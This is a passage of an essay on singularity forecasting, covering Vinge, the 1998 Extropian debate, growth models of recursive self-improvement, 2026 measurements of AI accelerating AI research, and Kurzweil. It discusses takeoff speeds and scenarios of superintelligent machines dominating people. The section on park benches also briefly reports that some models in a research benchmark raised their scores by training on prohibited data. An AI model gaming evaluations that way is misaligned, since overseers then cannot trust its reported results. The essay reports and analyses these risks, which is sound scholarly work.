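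In his 2005 talk, Vinge credited this worry to his friend Mike Gannis, who would trust only himself to become a god first. Vinge's remedy was for governments to encourage public research on amplification and let as many people as possible benefit from it, although he thought nobody could ban secret military work on it. He thought humanity as a whole was already wiser than any single human.

Wide access makes it harder for an elite to dominate everyone else, but it also gives dangerous abilities to more people, some of whom will misuse them. In 2007 Vinge asked how close technology was to "giving irritable individuals the power to kill us all". He did not explain how to protect people from both a dominant elite and dangerous individuals.

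### The best case and the first push

Vinge then imagined that people could have everything they hoped for. Humans would become their own successors. Those who preferred to stay as they were would live well, perhaps seeming to command godlike slaves, and nobody would have to die.

Even this unsettled Vinge. He argued that a mind that never grows cannot live for ever in any worthwhile way, because after a few thousand years it would seem more like a tape loop than a person. A mind that keeps growing avoids this, but it may eventually have little fellow-feeling for the person it used to be.

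The choice is probably less stark than that. Adults have outgrown the children they were, and few people mourn those children as dead. If a person wants each stage of growth at the time, the distance between the first stage and the last may not matter much. Vinge made a similar point when he wrote that the later being would still be everything the original was.

Vinge also saw a difficulty that has no parallel in growing up. He distinguished minds that only think faster than humans from minds that think better, and doubted that a thousand years of high-speed thought would give a dog's mind any human insight. The better minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows. They could copy parts of themselves and merge with others until it was unclear where one person ended and another began. He concluded that the new era was "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good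 and evil", which assumes separate minds with slow connections between them.

That conclusion goes too far. Ideas such as consent, punishment and fair shares depend on knowing who is who, but if a merged mind suffers, its suffering is bad however many people it contains.

Vinge considered the singularity inevitable, but he did not think people were helpless. Because they would start the process, they had some freedom to set its "initial conditions". He compared this to the way small things can trigger even the largest avalanche, and admitted that the right push might not be obvious.

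In his 2003 notes, Vinge thought the value of planning depended on the speed of the takeoff. In a soft takeoff, the change to superhuman control takes decades or even more than a century, which leaves time for experiments. In a hard takeoff, it takes a few hundred hours. His nightmare was a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race between two countries, with the equivalent of decades of spying squeezed into the last few hours. In 2005, he hoped that amplified researchers could keep up with their machines and give the last stages some thought.

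This hope is hard to reconcile with his argument about competition. If rivals would break a ban because each wants to be first, they would also break an agreement to go slowly. Amplification largely avoids this problem because it is profitable and a company can work on it without giving up its lead. On Vinge's own assumptions, the initial conditions that people can choose are mainly those that put no competitor at much of a disadvantage.

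### Stent's golden age and the 2007 talk

Vinge regularly asked how the world would look if he was wrong. In 1993 he thought it would resemble the future the molecular biologist Gunther Stent had described in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). Stent expected progress to stop within a few decades because it had succeeded.

Dickerson and Delbrück, a chemist and a biologist, explained Stent's reasoning in two reviews for their university, Caltech. Stent believed that progress depends on people with a strong desire to control the world around them, and that hardship in childhood produces this desire. Because progress makes life secure, he thought, each generation raises children who want control a little less. He took the hippies as an early sign of this change. He expected that a small minority would eventually keep the economy running while everyone else lived free of toil, much as he imagined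 people lived in Polynesia.

Stent also thought that chemistry and biology had few deep problems left, and that physics, though endless, was becoming too expensive and abstract to hold people's interest. Dickerson complained that Stent was being inconsistent, treating some sciences as finished because their subject was finite and others because theirs was not.

Dickerson had a better objection from history. Farming, too, had freed people from a constant struggle for food. Some early farmers may have spent the extra time idly, but others became craftsmen, and the food surplus eventually supported cities and writing. He imagined a scholar of hunting in 9000 BCE who complains that the young keep their prey in pens and have lost the will to chase it. The scholar is right about hunting, but he cannot imagine what people will do instead.

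Stent's forecast has failed so far, as research has grown enormously since 1969. But his mechanism has some merit, because population growth slowed for a similar reason when richer people chose to have smaller families. Machines could remove this limit because their motivation does not depend on a hard childhood, and Stent himself said that superhuman intelligence would upset his prediction.

In Vinge's version of the golden age people still want progress, but they can no longer achieve it. He came to think that software was the best argument against a singularity, because engineers might have all the computing power of a brain and never learn to organise it. In 2003 he offered a half-serious law in which the effectiveness E of software grows only with the logarithm of the power H of the hardware:

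E = c log H

If H doubles every two years, log H rises by the same amount every two years, so exponential progress in chips produces only steady progress in what computers can do. That might still reach the human level one day, but it would not run away.

Vinge developed the idea in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), his notes for a talk at the Long Now Foundation. In his scenario, software projects fail more and more spectacularly until customers stop paying for faster chips that nobody can use. Chip makers slow down, materials research stagnates, and Moore's law ends without having hit a physical limit. Vinge called this the Age of Failed Dreams and pictured elderly enthusiasts in 2040 asking where the singularity was. He then described three ways history might continue.

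In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes countries back into nuclear confrontation under the doctrine of mutually assured destruction (MAD). Nuclear war destroys civilisation in a single afternoon, and the survivors slowly die out. In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully to about three billion, education spreads, and people live long enough to care about the distant future. In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers, and archaeologists who can salvage old software become heroes. Vinge thought this future was the most probable of the three.

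Vinge did not give probabilities for the dangers, but nuclear war between countries worried him most. In 2007 many people feared nuclear terrorism, but he thought they had forgotten how close the world came to something far worse between 1970 and 1990, when countries could have fired tens of thousands of weapons within days, perhaps without any conscious political decision. He could think of no other threat in which human genius was "so explicitly aimed at our own destruction". Environmental decline mattered to him partly because it might bring back the nuclear confrontation.

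That is a good reason to rank nuclear war high, but intention is only part of the risk. The people who design these weapons also try to prevent their use, whereas there may be nobody watching for an accident with a useful technology. Vinge stressed how little anyone knew. He wanted self-sufficient settlements in space because humanity has only one history to learn from. The settlements would improve the chance that someone survived, and over thousands of years they would also show which ways of living are deadly. He admitted that cheap access to space would itself be almost a weapon of mass destruction.

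Despite all this, Vinge considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future. Because he also saw danger in a future without it, he regarded the singularity less as a threat to an otherwise safe world than his 1993 essay might suggest.

### The signs by December 2026

Vinge listed several symptoms that people should see if he was right, and others that they should see if he was wrong.

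| What Vinge expected | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hardware matches the brain before software does | Yes, on Moravec's estimate of the brain |
| If there is to be no singularity, chips level off in the early 2000s | They kept improving |
| Machines take over higher and higher jobs | Yes, but not in order of difficulty |
| A computer network wakes up by itself | No |
| Superhuman intelligence arrives between 2005 and 2030 | In some fields, with four years left |

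The speed of single processors nearly stopped rising in about 2005. Manufacturers turned to chips that do many calculations at once, which suited neural networks well. In 2003 Vinge had named two trends to watch, large software projects and the use of ideas from biology on massively parallel computers. The second trend produced modern AI, which now helps with large software projects by writing code.

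The Remote Labor Index directly tests his prediction about jobs. It measures how often an AI agent's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of them. By July 2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic published a result of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.

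This is extremely fast progress, although the agent still fell short of the professional on most projects. The average project was worth only $600, so the index covers tasks more than whole careers. It also measures what machines can do, not how many people have lost work. It therefore supports Vinge's forecast about automation much better than his forecast of "true technological unemployment".

In mathematics AI has gone much further. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists certified it the next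 day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

Vinge imagined automation taking over drudgery first and then more and more difficult work, with a shrinking elite of people above it. Automation has not followed that order. AI solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years while the best AI agents still failed most $600 freelance jobs. Progress was fastest where a machine could test its ideas without waiting for the outside world, as Vinge's analogy with evolution would suggest.

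The proof is also relevant to his claim that people will not understand what superhuman minds do. The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Yet people know exactly what it proves and that it is correct. A mind can therefore use methods that humans don't understand and still produce results that they can check, at least in a subject with such strict rules.

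Vinge's 2007 definition of a singularity requires minds that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. Nobody had built such a mind by December 2026, so if his abstract was predicting one, its deadline of 2023 was too early. His outer limit of 2030 looks much better. It was an unusually good forecast to have made in 1993, and far more accurate than Good's dates.

Vinge's expectation that amplification would be easier than AI has held up less well. In chess, where he recommended mixed teams, programs became so strong that a human partner could add little. Alpöge and Claude also worked as a mixed team. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge chose the approach, building on a 1969 proof of a similar statement, and found a substitute for a step that does not work with whole numbers. Claude then worked out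 crucial parts in which Alpöge admits he is not yet an expert.

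## The 1998 debate on how fast and how unpredictable the change would be

Some of Vinge's most careful critics were Extropians, who shared most of his hopes. The Extropians were a circle of technologists, writers and philosophers who gathered from 1988 around the magazine *Extropy* and later around an email list. The philosopher Max More, who co-founded the magazine, used "extropy" to mean roughly the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. The Extropians wanted technology to make people healthier, more intelligent and eventually immortal, and most of them trusted markets more than governments. They belonged to the wider transhumanist movement, which Bostrom joined in the 1990s. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes that movement as "fractious" and "quasi-utopian".

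The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings in up to 1,500 words each, as he told the email list in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998). The invited included Good, Drexler, Moravec and Stent, according to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, but none of them was among the 13 who commented. Vinge replied to each comment, and two weeks of open argument followed on the list in September.

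Most of the commenters accepted that machines would probably surpass people one day, but they disagreed with Vinge about how quickly everything else would change and whether anyone could foresee the result. Yudkowsky, then 18, was the main exception. He thought the singularity would be rapid, unavoidable and good. Vinge admitted he wanted to agree, but he noted that many successful ideologies had claimed that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not either claim was true.

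### Hanson's diminishing returns and More's "Surge"

Hanson thought timing was the central issue. In a post to the list on 7 September, he wrote that most thoughtful people would accept a prediction of superhuman machines and an unimaginable world if it allowed a billion years. Vinge expected the machines within decades and the unimaginable world a few years later, so he needed an argument that change would come that fast.

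People who expect a runaway often picture an engineer trying to make itself 1 per cent smarter. If the task stays equally hard, each success makes the next one quicker, and the engineer's intelligence reaches infinity on a finite date. Hanson objected that people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early and each further year adds less. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made chip designers far more capable for decades, yet Moore's law had not accelerated, because chips became harder to design as the designers improved.

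Hanson also distinguished a one-time jump in output from a faster rate of growth. A machine that halves the time needed for calculations makes some kinds of production cheaper, and the economy grows until it has adjusted to the lower costs. After that, growth may return to its old rate. Vinge had argued that faster simulation means faster progress, but Hanson pointed out that economic growth had risen enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. Computers had also become much faster in the twentieth century without much effect on growth.

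Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that computers might still have been too small a share of the world's total thinking to matter, but that their share would keep rising until they did most of it. Hanson answered that the economy would then double perhaps every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Most governments would still find that growth abrupt. The world economy took about twenty years to double at the time, and doubling every two years would multiply it about a thousandfold over the same period.

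Hanson (1998) thought rapid growth was possible. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he described two modes of economic growth. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience to consume limits how much they invest. In the fast mode, returns are so high that only the world's total wealth limits investment. He thought historical trends might lead to the fast mode in about a century and a half.

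Max More doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI or transform the world overnight. He pointed out that human-level intelligence already exists in humans, who have not yet redesigned it into anything better. A fast machine mind would still need better ideas about intelligence, and it would have to wait for the results of its experiments.

This comparison underestimates the machines. Programmers can copy software ten thousand times, or edit it and test the result the same day, and nobody can do either with a human brain. More's point about experiments is better, because copying a researcher doesn't shorten a year-long trial.

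Max More argued on economic grounds against an overnight transformation, because a superintelligence would need money, materials and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His argument is convincing for factories, hospitals and railways, but much less so for AI research, where one company can own the computers, write the software and use the result itself.

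The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made the objection mathematically. He wrote that a simple resistive term can remove any singularity. For example, the hyperbolic equation becomes

dx/dt = kx² − cx³

where c measures the resistance. Growth now stops when x reaches k/c. If c is a thousandth of k, x levels off at 1,000 and never reaches infinity. Benford was right about the mathematics, but someone who starts at 1 would still live through a thousandfold change, and the equation alone does not determine how large c is.

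Alexander Chislenko, a software researcher, distrusted the way people chose which trend to extrapolate. They had first watched population, which had seemed to follow a hyperbolic law, and then energy use, but growth in both had slowed. Next they watched expansion into space, then switched to computer memory and speed before that expansion had time to slow. He suspected that observers always pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. He had once calculated with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge accepted the general point but thought computing power deserved special attention because it plausibly leads to superhuman intelligence, which could then affect everything else.

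Vinge told several critics that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. He still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. On the list, he ranked a very hard takeoff as most likely, followed by no singularity at all because engineers would fail to manage complex software. Hanson then gave up, complaining that Vinge held dramatic opinions about speed but was unwilling to elaborate on them or defend them.

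### The returns to research

Yudkowsky had illustrated the runaway with a simple calculation. In it, researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and then computers take over the research. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and computing power reaches infinity four years after the start. Hanson asked whether doubling the number of people who design computers would halve the time a doubling takes. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the example only as an illustration.

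A small model, which economists developed later, shows what the two were disagreeing about. Let R be cumulative research, meaning all the research anyone has done so far, and let A be the level of AI software. Then

A = Rʳ

The exponent r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that better software does it proportionally faster:

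dR/dt = A

To double A, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before it, but the researchers now work twice as fast. The time for a doubling changes each time by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, the factor is 1 and growth is exponential. If r is 1.5, the factor is 0.79, and growth that starts with a 12-month doubling reaches infinity in about 58 months. If r is 0.7, the factor is 1.35, so software keeps improving, but each doubling takes about a third longer than the last.

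| Doublings completed | Years if r = 0.7 | Years if r = 1 | Years if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 53 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 20 | about 1,100 | 20 | 4.8 |

Hanson was right to reject Yudkowsky's illustration, in which every doubling takes half as long as the last, because it requires an infinite r, meaning that research never gets harder. But the runaway still happens when r is 1.5, even though research does get harder in that case. To rule out the runaway, Hanson needed to show that r is below 1, and his examples do not show this.

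Moore's law is a good illustration. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that maintaining its pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Returns diminished severely, but research effort had doubled only a little over four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, which puts r at around 5. Progress in chips did not accelerate, because humans did the research and their numbers grew at a fairly steady rate.

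For AI software, published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In a 2025 study for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last. At 1.2, if the first doubling takes 12 months, growth reaches infinity in about nine years. The estimates are so uncertain partly because researchers can't measure cumulative research directly and have to use substitutes such as spending or the number of people employed.

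More's objection also fits into the model. Suppose the supply of chips for experiments is fixed, so that doubling the quality of the software speeds up research by less than double:

dR/dt = Aᵅ, with α below 1

The factor becomes 2^(1/r − α), and a runaway requires r greater than 1/α. If α is 0.5, an r of 1.5 is no longer enough, and each doubling takes about 12 per cent longer than the one before. The outcome can therefore depend on how much AI research depends on having more chips, even if everyone agrees about r.

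The equation has to fail before the date when it reaches infinity. With r at 1.5, every doubling after the eleventh would take less than a month, while training a large model can take weeks or months. But by then the software would be about 2,000 times better than at the start, so this limit would not make the change gradual.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

In November 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up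 to AI, but was very unsure of that number. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

This was more than some well-informed people had expected. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the current name for the loop Good described. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times and was not confident. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

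A doubled speed is strong evidence against the view that AI contributes little to its own development, but it does not show whether r is above 1. When machines first join human researchers, progress speeds up whatever the value of r, because more research gets done. If r is low, the gain would later look like Hanson's one-time jump. Whether r is high or low would become clear only over several more doublings, as AI took over more of the work and each improvement came faster or slower than the last.

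Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but they don't contradict its own estimate. If AI speeds up 55 per cent of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process goes about twice as fast. In an online discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, one reader wrote that if coding had been half the work and nothing could replace the other half, even infinitely fast coding would only double the output.

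Much of the other half is deciding which experiments to run. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill separately from programming. They gave AI models eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data or improving a language model. The models could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip for up to 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid 24 human experts to attempt the problems under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

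Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched that standard with 2.3 times less computing time, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost, though the 95 per cent interval for the computing time figure is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. These results are relevant to More's argument that research has to wait for experiments, because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its estimate of the chance of a runaway driven by better research judgment alone rose from 51 to 88 per cent.

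But the quality of the models' final results did not improve any faster than before, doubling relative to the experts about every 14.6 months throughout. A model can reach a known standard much sooner without going much further beyond it, as Hanson would expect if later improvements are harder to find. The problems also had quick, clear feedback, and the three-month trend covers less than a year. The 88 per cent figure should therefore carry much less weight than the measurements.

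AI has done worse on questions that have no clear measure of success. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which researchers gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars to spend. The original authors firmly rejected both papers the agents wrote. The agents thought of some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor data, and both left more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. But the agents' failure to use all their time and money is still informative, because it doesn't depend on the reviewers' taste.

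OpenAI's researchers also give people most of the credit for new ideas. Agents at the company completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks people delegated. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). One of them said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Other researchers said agents still lacked good research judgment and produced poor work that people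 had to review closely before scaling it up, but one had no confidence that humans would keep their lead in ideas for long.

The model's assumption that AI does all the research was therefore still false in late 2026. People still chose most of the research directions, and AI made the work that followed much faster.

### The "opaque wall"

Vinge had written that the singularity puts an opaque wall across the future, because superhuman minds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond goldfish. Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly about anything, while people can and have general sciences of mind, computation and economics. He saw no reason why someone couldn't explain a new kind of mind to people, at least in outline. He expected the view of the future to fade gradually into a fog, as it always had.

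Finney pointed out that even an insect has a useful model of humans. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid and is often right, although it knows nothing about butterfly collecting. People might likewise be able to predict a few simple things about minds whose thoughts they could never follow.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, argued that prediction does not require certainty. Nobody knew that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American presidential election, but the evidence made it very likely. An event is unpredictable in Vinge's sense only if people have no reason to consider any outcome more likely than another.

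Nielsen added that the laws of physics and mathematics constrain every mind. Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity gives good reason to think no machine will ever send a signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists used only principles known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People can therefore discover limits on future technology without knowing how to build it. Nielsen admitted that these limits are less interesting than the future of politics or the economy, which experts struggle to predict even in ordinary times.

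Bostrom's objection mattered most for safety. If people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to steer the change. Vinge could not consistently claim that this world was completely unpredictable and also advise people to choose the initial conditions carefully.

The objection holds only if people know nothing about which choices are more likely to turn out well. Suppose one way of building a machine gives a 51 per cent chance of a good outcome and another gives 50 per cent. The future is still almost entirely unpredictable, but the first method is better, and with billions of lives at stake the difference is worth a great deal of effort. People do need some reason to believe that the first method is better.

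Bostrom thought such reasons existed. A superintelligence would have great power to make the world fit its values, so anyone who knew those values could predict roughly where the world was heading. He pictured the future as a set of tracks, each leading to the state of the world that is best by some set of values. The machine's creators would probably choose the track, since they would give it its values. He also expected almost any superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, so he rejected Vinge's idea that advanced aliens might exist but be too strange for astronomers to notice.

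Knowing a machine's values would still leave much of its behaviour unknown. A machine told to maximise pleasure might fill space with structures that no human could design or imagine. The prediction also fails if the creators fail to give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom's tracks are therefore more useful for showing what people need to get right than for forecasting what will happen.

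Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking past a certain point. Many of Vinge's fans rebuked others for trying, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge weakened his claim, saying only that progress driven by superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He still intuitively favoured the stronger claim, but he had come to think that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. He also agreed that speculating about such minds was worthwhile, and that in a slow takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death".

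### Park benches, rival groups and cheap weapons

Bostrom thought that intelligence and goals were separate, so he did not expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to rebel and choose a nobler goal. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

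He allowed that a machine could acquire such values by accident, but treated this as the result of a serious mistake. Wiener's bottle factory example had already shown how ordinary the mistake can be. A designer could bring about a universe of park benches without wanting one, by rewarding something easy to count and overlooking what the machine will do to raise the count. In a small example from *TasteVal*, some models raised their scores by training on prohibited data. The audit found no such cheating in the final submissions of the newest models, so the problem may be partly fixable, although those tasks had clear rules and someone checked every result.

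Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, was more concerned about differences between groups of people. If two groups start level and one improves its technology by 5 per cent a year and the other by 3 per cent, the first will be almost seven times as advanced after a century. The gap widens much faster if growth is hyperbolic. In the earlier example, a curve starts at 1 and reaches infinity in 100 years. If a rival starts at 0.9 and grows by the same rule, by year 99 the leader has reached 100 and the rival only about 8, so a head start of about 10 per cent has become a twelvefold advantage.

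Sandberg also described opposing forces that limit how far one group can get ahead. Groups sell technology to each other, read each other's research and copy what works. In Sweden, mobile phones were a toy for the rich in the 1980s, but by 1998 a sizeable share of the population owned one. Complex projects need specialists from many fields, so a small group can't easily get ahead in everything. He thought it unlikely that any single technology would give its first owner unlimited power, because the owner would have to be unstoppable, able to detect every rival project and willing to use force against it. The United States had nuclear weapons first but could not prevent other countries from building them.

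AI research in 2026 gave some support to both sides of Sandberg's argument but did not settle whether knowledge spreads faster than the leader advances. According to The Indian Express, most of Anthropic's acceleration came from models it had not released, so the company was building new tools with tools its customers did not have. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents rose 62 per cent between September and October, while use at the 90th percentile rose 105 per cent. But several companies were competing closely, and much of their knowledge spread through published research, products and people who changed jobs.

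Nielsen doubted that superintelligent machines would dominate people. Very intelligent beings may have neither the wish nor the ability to control everyone else's life; the physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. Humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth, because each is dominant in its own niche. Machines might similarly want something that people hardly use.

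Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria and suggested that superhuman minds might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where they could think faster. Unfortunately, he added, some second- and third-rate superhumans might be stuck on Earth with everyone else. His reply has merit, because machines that need electricity and land for power stations compete with people for resources even if they have no interest in ruling. Feynman's example shows only that some intelligent beings don't seek power, and if there are many machines, a single ambitious one could be enough to cause trouble.

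The novelist David Brin thought that standing still was more dangerous than rapid change. Weapons of mass destruction were spreading to more countries, groups and individuals, so people needed "a rapid expansion in sanity and wisdom" to survive them. He saw three possible futures: a leap to a more knowledgeable society, self-destruction, or a retreat to a traditional society that discourages exploration. He believed in a coming singularity partly because he found the alternative "simply too awful to accept".

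Brin showed why wisdom is desirable but gave little reason to expect it, since awful things often happen. The technology that helps people think could also help them build weapons, and one person can use a new weapon, while making institutions wiser requires millions of people to agree. Brin's best answer was that openness lets people hold each other to account. Science, markets and democracy all work by exposing mistakes, and he thought that freer information would strengthen them. Openness helps against a corrupt official or a bad theory, but publishing the recipe for an engineered virus would help attackers before it helped defenders.

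Vinge replied that a leap to superhuman intelligence did not rule out the destruction of humanity, and he thought it quite plausible that humanity would destroy itself. He feared that the 1990s, which many people saw as the beginning of a more peaceful age, might be only a short pause before weapons capable of this became widely available. He thought that intelligent life destroying itself would explain the absence of signs of alien civilizations better than the singularity did.

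## Ray Kurzweil: abundance from exponential progress, 1999–2005

Vinge thought the lack of any sign of other civilisations might mean that intelligent species destroy themselves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil concluded instead that humanity was probably first. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that a species with computers needs only a few centuries to fill its surroundings with machine intelligence and spread outwards at nearly the speed of light, so people should already have noticed any older civilisation. He considered whether such civilisations might be too far away or hiding, but not whether they might have destroyed themselves.

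Kurzweil came to forecasting through business. He built reading machines and speech-recognition software, and in the 1970s he noticed that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong. He began to chart the price and power of electronics so he could design products for the computers people would own a few years later. He turned the charts into a general theory in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and developed it in the 2001 essay and a 2005 book.

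### The law of accelerating returns

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that evolution, in which he includes technology, speeds up exponentially because each stage provides better tools for making the next. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he pointed out that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now design new computers using existing ones. The growth rate itself also rises, because as computing gets cheaper, people buy more of it and the industry spends more on research.

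Progress with any one method follows an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off. Kurzweil thought that engineers who see a limit coming look harder for a replacement, which then begins its own S-curve. As evidence, he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 machines from the twentieth century. Engineers had moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally integrated circuits. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law describes only the last of these five methods. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but they were still shrinking transistors after 2019.

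The 2001 essay also contains a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to the power of existing computers:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then added N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially too, as eᵍᵗ:

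dW/dt = c₂NV

The growth rate of V is now proportional to N, so it also rises exponentially, and the solution is

V = V₀ exp[(k/g)(eᵍᵗ − 1)]

where k is the growth rate at the start. This is double exponential growth. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, but V is finite at every date, so the curve has no mathematical singularity. Kurzweil printed a different solution, in which the exponent grows only with the square of time. The slip does him no harm, because his assumptions do lead to the double exponential he wanted.

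His own data are a bigger problem for the model. The curve he fitted to the 49 machines is

log₁₀C = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

where C is the number of calculations per second for $1,000. On this curve the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000, and the growth rate roughly doubles between 1945 and 2005. According to the model, the growth rate should have risen in step with spending. But spending rose many thousandfold in those sixty years, from a handful of projects to an industry with revenue of over a trillion dollars a year. Most of the extra money apparently went on problems that had become harder, as Hanson would have expected. If so, the growth rate may fall once spending on computers can no longer grow much faster than the economy.

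### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He had estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate is 1 in 2000, it is 2^(t/10) after t years, and the total for the century is

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = 10 × (2¹⁰ − 1)/ln 2 ≈ 14,800 years

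He seems to have reached 20,000 by applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. The total depends much less on this choice of method than on the doubling time and how long the doubling lasts.

| Assumption about the rate of progress | Years of progress, 2000–2100 |
|---|---|
| Stays at the level of 2000 | 100 |
| Doubles every 20 years | about 890 |
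| Doubles every decade until 2050, then stays level | about 2,050 |
| Doubles every decade throughout | about 14,800 |

In the last case, half of the century's progress comes after 2090, so the claim is mostly about decades for which nobody has data. It is also unclear how to measure a year of progress. On Kurzweil's assumption, the world made nearly eighty years' worth of progress between 2000 and December 2026, and was by then advancing more than six times as fast as in 2000. That is hard to believe about cars, houses or hospital care, though easy to believe about AI.

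### Long life, wealth and merger

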